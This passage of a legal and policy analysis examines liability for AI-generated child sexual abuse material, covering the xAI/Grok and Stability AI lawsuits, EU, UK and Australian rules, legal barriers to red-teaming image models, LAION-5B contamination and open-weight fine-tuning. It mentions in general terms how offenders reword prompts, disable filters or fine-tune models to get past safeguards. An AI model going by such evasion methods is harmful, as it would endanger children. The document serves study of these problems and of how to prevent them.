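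It is also unclear whether CSAM counts as a systemic risk. The Act defines such risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer can point out that much smaller models make abuse images too. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI signed in 2025, names four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
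- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code's list of systemic risks does not include CSAM, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A developer could follow the code and still dispute Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' view that a proper assessment would identify CSAM as a risk.

### Australia's codes and standards

Australia was early to write rules specifically for image generators. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry groups draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registers them if they are good enough. If not, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead.

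One such standard, in force since December 2024, covers many websites and apps, including generators that could produce illegal or other extreme sexual material and platforms that distribute models. The provider of a high-risk generator must identify safety features that would reduce that risk, build in suitable ones and keep testing the model. Breaches can carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A separate code requires search engines to limit AI-generated abuse material in their results and built-in AI tools.

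In September 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, formally warned a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Two months later the company blocked Australian users. The regulator got that result without a fine or a trial, but the block applies only to Australia, and users who disguise their location may still get in.

### The United States

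The United States has no comparable federal regulator, so state attorneys general have tried to fill the role. In January 2026, 35 of them wrote to xAI. The letter, which NAAG quotes, asked the company to delete the images, suspend the users who made them and make sure its new safeguards did not "merely place NCII [non-consensual intimate images] creation behind a paywall". The letter cannot compel xAI to act, but it makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

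California had already opened an inquiry, which CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* mentions, and the state's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair-competition law against the operators of 16 nudification sites, and several went offline. These cases can force one company to change, but they don't require other companies to assess their risks in advance.

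The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images helps only after someone has posted them. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more to influence design. It would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by:

- failing to take reasonable care in design
- failing to give adequate warnings
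- breaking an express promise about the product
- selling a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect

The bill would count mental anguish and damage to reputation as harm. Victims, states and the US attorney general could sue, and a developer could not use its terms of service to avoid liability. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either house of Congress had passed the bill.

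The bill would settle whether Grok is a product and whether distress without physical injury is enough to support a claim, two disputed points that could defeat the teenagers in *Doe v. xAI*. But it would leave juries to decide what reasonable care means, case by case and after the harm has occurred. The Kids Online Safety Act, which sponsors reintroduced in 2025 after an earlier version failed, would create a duty of care for platforms. It focuses on children who use those platforms, so it would do less for a child whose photograph a stranger puts into an image generator.

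### What reasonable care would consist of

In April 2024, Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and the group All Tech Is Human persuaded ten companies to adopt a set of "Safety by Design" principles. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai, but not xAI. They promised to take precautions when they develop, release and maintain their models, and to report on their progress. No public authority can fine a company for breaking those promises, though a consumer-protection agency might treat a false public claim about safety as deception.

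| Measure | Safety by Design | Legal duty | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep abuse material out of training data | Yes | EU developers must publish a summary of their training data | Difficult without access to the data |
| Test the model for misuse | Yes | AI Act for the largest models; Australian standard | Inspect the records and repeat the tests the law allows |
| Block abusive requests and results | Yes | UK, EU and Australia, for the services they cover | Use test accounts |
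| Write a risk assessment | Only progress reports | UK and EU | Read it and check the date |
| Mark pictures as AI-generated | Yes | AI Act | Examine a generated file |

Labelling images as AI-generated is the easiest safeguard to verify, but it does the least to prevent abuse, because a sexual image of a real child harms her whether or not the file contains a label.

Filters matter more, but a short test provides little evidence that they work. If a tester tries *n* times to get past a filter and never succeeds, the filter's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 unsuccessful attempts, the filter might still let through one request in 333. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 unsuccessful attempts. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but offenders keep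 changing their wording until something works.

Regulators can also measure how quickly a company responds. In May 2026, X agreed to targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content in the UK, and to give Ofcom quarterly performance data for a year (Ofcom, 2026). Under a similar agreement on generated images, regulators could track how long known weaknesses go unfixed and how often suspended users return.

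Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, and an outside estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If both figures are right, there were about 28 million or more users per team member. The ratio alone doesn't prove carelessness, because automated filters can handle most requests, but such a small team could hardly have studied every new feature before launch.

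Reasonable care for a service like Grok would at least include a written risk assessment before users could edit photographs of strangers, checks on both the request and the finished picture, enough staff to act on warnings, and a way to switch the feature off if the checks failed. None of this requires new technology, and X limited the feature within weeks once governments and the public objected.

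### Objections and replies

Companies complain that words such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" don't tell them what to do. Codes of practice are the usual answer, but the more detailed they are, the more they are criticised for dictating too much. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons argues that rules for chatbots would add complexity to British legislation that is already too prescriptive. Companies with a code to follow are also tempted to do only what it lists. Keeping the general duty to assess new risks alongside the code is a sensible compromise, because no code written in 2024 would have mentioned a chatbot that publicly replies to posts with digitally undressed images of people.

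Like strict liability, fines for letting abuse through encourage companies to block lawful pictures too. The UK law requires providers to consider freedom of expression and to let users complain about wrongly removed posts, but neither requirement gives an artist a right to make a picture. The risk of blocking lawful pictures is a weak argument against refusing sexual edits of a child's photograph.

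Small developers cannot afford the lawyers, auditors and testers that the largest companies have. The UK takes account of a provider's capacity, and the EU's toughest platform duties apply only to the biggest services. But a nudification app with a handful of staff can do great harm. Child-protection groups therefore argue in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026) that high-risk platforms should have to meet the illegal-content duties regardless of size. Risk is a better test than size for dangerous features, because a two-person company that cannot afford to check sexual edits of strangers' photographs can choose not to offer them.

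The American government objects to some of these rules on policy grounds. Cook and Chan report that the Justice Department supports X's attempt to have its EU fine annulled, and that the Commission replies that Europe has a "sovereign right" to make its own laws. In his executive order against state AI regulation, President Trump called for a federal law that would override state rules but leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception weakens the argument that duties to prevent CSAM conflict with federal policy, though a broad state law could still go beyond child safety.

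There is also doubt about whether these duties work. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the British duties to protect children began. This suggests that written assessments don't quickly change what people encounter, though nine months is a short time and the finding is not about CSAM. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification systems, which took effect in the first week of December, or just firmer enforcement of the duties it already had. Ofcom and the Commission have each been investigating X over Grok for more than ten months without a decision, while the Amsterdam court, which had much less to decide, ruled in five weeks.

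## Testing models and cleaning training data without breaking the law

xAI's excuse in the Amsterdam case, that some tests of Grok would be illegal, didn't help the company, but it was not absurd. The law increasingly expects developers to know whether their models can produce CSAM, and the most direct way to find out is to ask for some. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an image that it may be a crime to make or keep. Training data poses a similar problem, because a developer that searches its data and finds abuse images then knows that it has them.

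### Why American companies avoid direct tests

US federal law has no general exemption for safety research. Liability depends on whether someone knowingly produced or possessed an illegal image, and a good motive is no defence. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a radio journalist who said he had traded abuse images online as research for a story. A company's tester who keeps prompting a model until it generates an illegal image is producing that image deliberately, even though her reason is more sympathetic and she would prefer the model to refuse.

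The defence for people who possessed fewer than three images doesn't cover production, and testing can easily exceed its limit. Suppose a model produces an illegal image for 1 percent of abusive requests, and a team sends it 1,000 such requests. The team should expect about ten illegal images, and its chance of getting two or fewer is about 0.3 percent. Two images are enough to show that a model can fail, but not to measure how often it fails or whether a fix has worked.

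The defence that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image is no help against an obscenity charge.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes red-teaming with CSAM, "even simulated", as illegal in the United States. This is slightly overstated, since the First Amendment probably protects a realistic image that is not obscene and shows no identifiable child. But a tester can't know in advance which kind of image the model will return. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a company over good-faith testing, but the five-year minimum sentence for producing an obscene image gives a company's lawyers enough reason to refuse to allow it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, reports that legal risk is holding back such tests at mainstream AI companies.

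Companies therefore test indirectly. They can check whether a filter would block a request without letting the model generate an image, or study how the model combines harmless concepts. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary results from one such experiment, which produced nothing illegal. Researchers filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. This suggests that imperfect filtering of training data may leave a dangerous ability in place.

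Some developers of safety tools depend on outside partners who are authorised to handle CSAM. An engineer at Thorn, the child-protection non-profit, told Mithani that waiting for partners' feedback slows its work, and that Thorn would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Indirect tests can provide good evidence that a model is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### The duty to report

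Under section 2258A of title 18, an online provider that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The duty covers the main child pornography offences but not obscene drawings that are illegal only under section 1466A.

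Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher, points out that the law does not require platforms to search for CSAM. One reason is that if the government made companies search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and defendants could challenge the evidence as coming from an unconstitutional search.

This gives developers a reason not to screen their training data. A developer that screens carefully learns of illegal files and then has paperwork to do and the files to look after, whereas it would have nothing to report if it never screened. Amazon's 1.1 million reports in 2025 are a sign that it looked, but they are weak evidence of whether its data was worse than anyone else's.

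Read literally, the reporting duty could also require a company to report its own employee for generating a realistic abuse image while testing a model. The statute protects providers that carry out their reporting duties, but that protection would not obviously cover making the image.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Pfefferkorn proposed one for red-teaming in the Stanford research and again in a *New York Times* article, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). She told Mithani that a narrow act of Congress would help most. The Justice Department could also publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, and it would not bind state prosecutors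 or stop a child's family from suing.

Offenders could pose as testers to use a safe harbour, so Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most independent researchers. An offender could still set up a company, so the safe harbour would also need to require registration and records of each test. It should probably exclude tests that use a real child's photograph, because those harm the child even if the tester means well.

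OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states to protect good-faith safety research and asks the federal government to allow image-based red-teaming in cooperation with the Justice Department. It accepts that the protection should not cover negligent or reckless conduct. Such a rule would benefit both OpenAI and its critics, because a company that is legally allowed to test its model has less excuse for not knowing what the model does.

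Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its CSAM possession law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025 to encourage developers to screen training data. The bill would legally protect companies that comply in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That would help with cleaning data, which is a different activity from generating test images. In August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of federal AI bills.

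Congress has considered narrow immunities in this area. The Senate took up the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police (Congressional Record, 2026). A safe harbour for red-teaming faces more political resistance. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people on Capitol Hill see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

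### The British testing defence

English law has long had a defence for people who need to make an indecent image to prevent or investigate crime, but a company would have to persuade a court that it covers product testing. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for CSAM. The government replaced the Bill's existing power to authorise some tests with a broader one that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and text such as advice on grooming.

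Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State create defences, through regulations, for people the government has authorised to test technology. The testing must have one of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted the technology for creating prohibited material
- finding out whether people could use it to create such material, whatever its maker intended

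The first suits a suspicious model found online, and the second an ordinary image generator before release. The defences can also cover acts "in connection with" a test, which should include storing the results. Section 112 lists the offences to which the defences apply, including making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing an abuse-image generator, and creating a fake intimate image of an adult.

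The Act doesn't specify who qualifies for authorisation. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) mentions technology companies and child-protection charities. Hanson promised the Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Hansard), but the Act says only that the regulations *may* impose conditions, charge fees and create offences for breaches. The regulations need Parliament's approval, so it can at least reject a version without safeguards.

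The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it is not itself a defence. No regulations were publicly known by early December, so nobody could safely rely on a defence made by regulations. During the Bill's passage, DIGIT reported prematurely that the government had approved charities and companies to test AI systems.

Even good regulations would leave two gaps. The defence concerns what a technology can produce, so it probably doesn't protect a developer searching its training data for abuse images. It also covers only offences under UK law. An American company could have an authorised team in London generate the images, but it would risk breaking US law if the team sent them to colleagues in California.

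### Should testing be compulsory?

A testing defence helps only companies that want to test. In *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pixel Envy supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Compulsory testing would also cover such companies, and would stop careful developers from losing customers to rivals that release first. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation calls for a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design. It is hard to see how a company could prove that its safeguards work without testing them, although the foundation doesn't quite demand direct tests.

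On the other hand, every direct test of a model that can make abuse images creates new ones that somebody may have to look at. If thousands of small developers had to run such tests, thousands more people would have permission to make the images, and some of the images would leak. Passing would also prove little unless the developer made a very large number of attempts. And a company that must record its own failures creates evidence that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use against it, so it may test only as thoroughly as the rules require.

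The constitutional objection to compulsory searches is weaker here, because a company testing its own model doesn't open anyone's private files. The practical objections are serious, but they mostly concern who does the testing. A law could require every developer of a model that makes realistic pictures of people to test it indirectly, and leave direct tests of the riskiest models to a few authorised bodies. Britain would have to authorise those bodies before imposing such a duty, because otherwise developers would have to break one law to comply with the other.

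### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of about five billion web links with captions. Anyone who wanted the pictures had to download them from the original sites. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which showed that some of the links led to known abuse images.

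Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out pictures that were likely to be sexual. He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, to compare their hashes (digital fingerprints calculated from a picture) with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the matches, so the researchers did not have to view the images. Press reports gave more than 3,200 suspected images, about 1,000 of which outside experts had confirmed. *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) gives at least 1,679 instances. The counts probably differ because they reflect different stages of checking.

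Even the highest figure is less than one link in a million, but it is a minimum because many links no longer worked by 2023 and hash matching mostly finds images that somebody has already catalogued.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and the Stanford team. It could not recall copies people had already downloaded or change models already trained on them. Gupta names Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Midjourney among the models built on the dataset. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on selected parts of the dataset, so the Stanford figures do not measure how many abuse images were in its training data.

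### What a developer knew about its data

A developer that unknowingly downloads an abuse image among billions of others does not commit the federal possession offence, which requires knowledge. Since December 2023, developers have known that a large unscreened collection from the web probably contains abuse images, but that general awareness is not knowledge of a particular file. Prosecutors could argue wilful blindness if a company cancelled a hash check because staff expected it to find something. Never arranging a check looks more like negligence.

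English law is stricter. A person who possesses an indecent image of a child without having seen it has a defence only if they also had no cause to suspect what it was. A developer with unscreened web data would find it hard to prove today that it had no cause for suspicion.

Negligence is the more realistic risk for older models too, although their developers can say that nobody had yet found CSAM in LAION-5B. But they did have some warning. Gupta reports that reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, raised severe ethical concerns about harmful material in the dataset. The conference still accepted the LAION-5B paper and gave it an award.

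Once someone tells a developer which files are illegal, keeping them for training is knowing possession. The defence for possessing fewer than three images would not cover a company that finds 1,000. If the developer is an online provider, it must report the files and preserve the contents of its report for a year, so it can't delete everything. It should remove the files from its training data, securely store what it must preserve and let as few people as possible see it. A university laboratory that runs no online service may have no duty to report, but calling the police or NCMEC would be safest.

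### Does a trained model contain the images?

A developer that deletes CSAM from its training data still has the model it trained on those images. If the model counts as containing the images under the law, everyone with a copy of it might possess CSAM.

Gupta argues that models can memorise training pictures, but that weights are probably not a "visual depiction" under current US law. The second claim is less certain than he suggests, because the federal definition includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Prosecutors could argue that a memorised picture meets this definition. The defence would answer that Congress meant ordinary image files, and it could make a similar argument under the similar British rule.

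Whether a model has memorised a picture is a question of fact. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images for each caption. They recovered only about 100 near-copies. The model file also has only roughly two bytes per training picture, far too little to store them all. But duplication makes memorisation more likely, and many copies of some abuse images have circulated for decades. A model that an offender has fine-tuned on a small set of pictures is even more likely to reproduce them.

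Copyright courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. Unlike the High Court in the *Getty* case, a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics memorised from their training data. The sensible approach is to ask whether a particular model can reproduce a particular image. Treating every model as CSAM if its training data included one abuse image would turn ordinary users of old image generators into suspects, though the knowledge requirement would protect most of them.

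Gupta wants Congress to ban models trained primarily to create CSAM. He warns that a definition requiring training on real abuse images would leave a loophole, because someone could train a second model on the first one's output. The British generator offence avoids this loophole because it depends on a model's purpose rather than its training data. Training data could still matter in American courts, because two judges in *Anderegg* suggested that training on real abuse images might revive the argument for banning synthetic ones.

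### The August 2026 lawsuit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026, a woman whose childhood abuse images have circulated online for about two decades sued xAI in a federal court in California. Her two main claims about training, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, are that xAI used CSAM to train Grok and then used images Grok had generated to train it further. The proposed class could include thousands of people. xAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. By early December, no court was publicly known to have ruled on the allegations.

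There is little published evidence for the first claim. The complaint argues that because Grok's terms treat posts on X as training material, any CSAM posted there was probably included. But the terms only show what xAI allowed itself to use. It may have filtered the posts first, in which case the main question would be how well the filter worked.

The complaint also alleges that deepfakes made with Grok matched known hashes of her abuse images. A hash normally changes when the picture changes, although tools such as PhotoDNA tolerate small edits. A match therefore suggests that Grok returned an existing image almost unaltered, most likely because a user had uploaded it. That would be serious, but it wouldn't show that xAI had trained on the image. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports another allegation that the Canadian Centre for Child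 Protection identified AI-generated material depicting her. That material could also have come from an upload.

If Grok's logs show that it produced the plaintiff's likeness from a written request alone, with no photograph, it would be much more likely that xAI had trained it on her images. The best proof would come from comparing the hashes of her images with those of xAI's training files. An expert could do this on xAI's computers and give the lawyers only the list of matches, so that nobody had to copy or view the pictures. If xAI no longer has the original files, the plaintiff would need its download records, or an expert willing to test whether the model has memorised her images. That test could produce CSAM, and American law has no clear exemption for the expert either.

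A match alone would not be enough for her claim under section 2255, often called Masha's Law, because she must also prove that xAI acted knowingly. She may face the same objection as the Wyoming plaintiff in *Doe v. xAI*, because any offence by xAI took place after she had grown up.

Her second claim may be easier to prove. By January 2026 xAI knew that people were using Grok to sexualise pictures of children. Musk wrote that month that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, but a company that had read the complaints had good reason to check Grok's output before training on it. If internal records show that xAI trained on Grok's pictures without checking them, it could hardly blame an unknown website for what they contained. She would still have to show that some of the pictures were CSAM and that xAI knew it.

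The plaintiffs in *Doe v. xAI* similarly allege that Stability AI's models were trained on CSAM, according to Lieff Cabraser. They have independent evidence about the dataset from the Stanford findings, while the plaintiff in the August case has no such evidence for Grok. But Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion more than a year before those findings, so the findings are better evidence of what was in the data than of what the company knew when it trained the model.

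## Open-weight developers, fine-tuners and hosts

The three Tennessee teenagers in *Doe v. xAI* now allege that the person who sexualised their photographs used a phone app that relied on Stability AI's tools. To win against Stability AI, they have to persuade the court to hold the company responsible for pictures it probably never saw. If the allegation is true, the developer, the app's operator and the user were all different parties, and a fine-tuner and a hosting site may have come in between. With Grok, one company trained the model, ran it and published many of the results.

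### The claims against Stability AI

The amended complaint makes the same five claims against Stability AI as against xAI. According to Lieff Cabraser, it proposes a separate nationwide class for people whose childhood photographs were processed by apps built on Stability AI's models. No ruling on the claims against Stability AI had become public by early December 2026.

According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights in August 2022 although it knew that the training data contained CSAM. They also allege that it strengthened the safeguards in version 2.0, then rolled them back when users complained. Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told NPR that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead. Stability AI responded that it has robust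 safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong" (Huo), but this response doesn't address the alleged changes to the safeguards between versions.

The allegation about the training data is hard to prove without internal evidence, because the Stanford findings on LAION-5B came too late to show what Stability AI knew at the first release. They came five months after even SDXL, the July 2023 model with which the company seems to have abandoned its stricter approach. But if Stability AI kept offering the old versions in 2024, it did so knowing what the dataset had contained.

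The alleged retreat is a better argument because it doesn't depend on what was in the dataset. In November 2022, Stability AI said it had filtered sexual content out of version 2.0's training data to limit the model's ability to generate CSAM, according to a report in The Verge that Huo cites. So the company foresaw the danger and tried to fix it within three months of its first release. In a design-defect case, the plaintiffs can point to version 2.0 as the safer design. The company could reply that version 2.0 was worse at lawful tasks, such as imitating artists' styles, and that a jury has to weigh that loss.

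The claim that Stability AI produced CSAM looks weak. If the app ran a downloaded copy of the model, the company's computers did not generate the images and nobody at the company knew of the request. The trafficking claim is even weaker, because there is no public sign that the company earned anything from this user. The case will probably depend on negligence and defective design.

Under American product law, the maker of a component is generally not liable for the finished product unless the component was itself defective or its maker helped substantially with the finished product's design. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos parts that other companies had supplied for use with them on a warship. Stability AI can make the same argument about an app that accepted a child's photograph without any check,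 but not about the ability to make realistic sexual pictures, if that ability came with the model.

It therefore matters which version the app used and whether anyone had altered it, but neither fact is public. An alteration would not automatically free Stability AI from liability. California excuses a manufacturer only if the later change was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. People have been fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for sexual images since 2022, which could make it hard to argue that such a change was unforeseeable.

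### Did the stricter version reduce misuse?

Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned models that users had posted on Civitai for each generation of Stable Diffusion.

| Generation | Sexual content in training data | Fine-tuned models tagged as adult | Adult models for each other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
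| SDXL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall of more than 99 percent in the third column overstates the filter's effect. The ratios imply that other fine-tuned models also fell by about 99 percent, from roughly 76,000 to 930, and most of the drop occurred because hardly anyone wanted version 2.x for anything. The share of adult models is a fairer measure. It fell from about a third to a sixth, then rose to about 41 percent with SDXL.

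That is still a large difference, and the unpopularity fits the plaintiffs' claim that Stability AI gave up its safeguards to win users back. But Kamachee and colleagues concede that changes in the models' architecture or in users' tastes may have contributed. They infer the return to sexual training data from how people used SDXL, because its technical report gives no details. They also measured adult content in general, most of which may be lawful.

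A developer's statement that it filtered its training data proves little, as newer video models show. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported in one sentence that it had filtered the data for its open-weight Wan models, yet Wan accounted for 66.5 percent of the nudification videos that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined on the forum 4chan. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4 percent of the images. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open-weight video models about their safeguards, only one replied.

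A company that keeps its model closed has the means to prevent abuse, but it still has to use them. In November 2025, the same researchers found proportionally less adult material on Reddit from Grok's video tool than from the leading open models, yet the Grok scandal began a few weeks later.

### Who changed the model last?

In the German study of providers' criminal liability, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that when a third party modifies a model, liability for assisting the user shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further removed from the crime, so its intent is harder to establish. Liability does not shift if the original developer makes the modification itself. They also warn that anyone whose contribution enabled the misuse may still be liable.

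Assigning liability to whoever modified a model last is convenient but crude. Suppose a university trains a general-purpose model, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on adult pornography. A third person adds the likeness of a real child. A fourth compresses the file so that it runs on cheaper computers, and uploads it again. The fourth person modified the model last but did not change what it can depict. The person who added the child's likeness is plainly more to blame. Courts would do better to ask who added the dangerous ability and what each person knew about it.

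Often no supplier makes the final change to a model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of model-sharing sites, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged as depicting celebrities, 80 percent of which were small add-on files. A user who combines such a file with a base model at home makes the final change, and the suppliers of the two files may not know of each other.

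American courts have no rule about the last modifier, but they would probably reach similar results. Someone who trains a model to make sexual pictures of one child wants people to make such pictures. The original developer looks more like the gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson*, who knew that some customers would commit crimes. Offences that target the tool also fall mainly on the fine-tuner. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a directive that addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material. The directive still needed formal adoption.

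Fine-tuners are poor targets for a damages claim. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times but had tipped their makers only about $1,500 in total, or four cents per model. Criminal charges and bans could achieve more, because a few people upload many of the models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 models. In their narrower sample of roughly 2,100 deepfake models from two sites, 96 percent depicted women.

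### Releases that nobody can take back

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would judge a hosted model's safeguards at each request and a downloadable model's safeguards at the time of download. The rule reflects what the developer can still do in each case. The law can fairly expect a company that runs its own model to respond to every warning.

While an open-weight developer still offers its model files, it can replace them with a safer version or remove them. This affects later downloads from its own page but not existing copies. Runway, the AI company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other users uploaded it again. Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on the site more than two years after its release.

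Once strangers are distributing copies of an open-weight model, there is almost nothing more the law could require its developer to do. The developer's liability should then depend on whether it took enough care when it released the model, and whether it kept offering the files after learning of a serious flaw.

That makes the release decision more important than it is for a hosted model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a flaw leads to 50 illegal images a month. A hosted provider that fixes it after two months has allowed 100 images. An open-weight model that people use for five years allows 3,000. The expected harm is 30 times as large, so under Judge Hand's formula the developer should be willing to spend up to 30 times as much on finding the flaw before release. The multiple shrinks if users move on to newer models and grows if fine-tuners build on the flawed one.

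Some of that extra care would go into testing. Developers ordinarily test a model as released, but people will alter an open-weight model, so its developer also needs to test how it behaves after retraining. None of the ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported doing this. A developer can also offer a model first as a hosted service and publish the weights only after seeing how people misuse it, though small laboratories may find that expensive. Researchers are also developing models that resist retraining. One experimental method withstood up to 2,500 training steps on sexual images, but most such methods are still easy to defeat.

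The EU's new ban makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and the ban took effect on 2 December. As INHOPE explains, the final wording covers a general-purpose system if it lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates CSAM "without significant technical modification".

Many cases about open models could depend on those last words. If a model makes abuse images as soon as a user turns off its filter, the user has hardly made a significant modification, and the ban seems to apply. If the developer removed sexual content from the training data and a user has to retrain the model first, the ban probably covers the fine-tuner but not the developer. Stability AI's 2.0 approach would protect a developer much better than its first one.

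A developer that publishes only model weights could make a serious argument that the AI Act's ban applies only to whoever builds the app. The Act bans certain AI systems, and it treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The developer could not rely on the Act's exemption for open-source systems, which does not cover prohibited practices.

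Arkansas avoids that problem. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

### Would liability end open research?

Opponents of liability argue that it would punish the wrong people. Older models are already on many computers, so offenders could keep using them, while universities that share their weights would need lawyers, and many would stop sharing. Open weights let outsiders study how models fail, and they keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. Even Mojica-Hanke and colleagues worry that German law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who publish models. Liability would also fall unevenly, since a German or American court could reach a local start-up much more easily than a developer in China.

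The weakest part of this case is the claim that new rules cannot help because old models exist. In August 2024 the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model, and uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December, 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons there depicted real people. People who make deepfakes evidently wanted a better model than those they had, so each new release matters.

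Kamachee and colleagues compare the problem to film and music piracy. They cite a study in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although the pirated copies still existed. The comparison is loose, because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas an abuse image has no lawful substitute. But many people who make deepfakes of others are teenagers with little technical skill. Some of them will give up if the easy tool disappears, even if determined adult offenders do not.

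The objection about research is stronger against liability without fault. During the negotiations over the EU ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin non-profit, warned against holding providers liable for every conceivable use, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get round the safeguards. It also pointed out that open-source AI can include safeguards.

A negligence rule would require very little of a laboratory that publishes a model for medical scans, and much more of a company that trains a photorealistic model on pornography and releases it to everyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That should protect most academics from product liability claims, but not companies whose business is image models.

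### What hosts know and what they remove

Hosts are easier to reach than anonymous fine-tuners, and they can take a model down. In late 2024, Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models for making them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing innocent sample pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found model descriptions on the site that openly mentioned sexual training data, so Civitai could have learned what some of these models were for by reading them.

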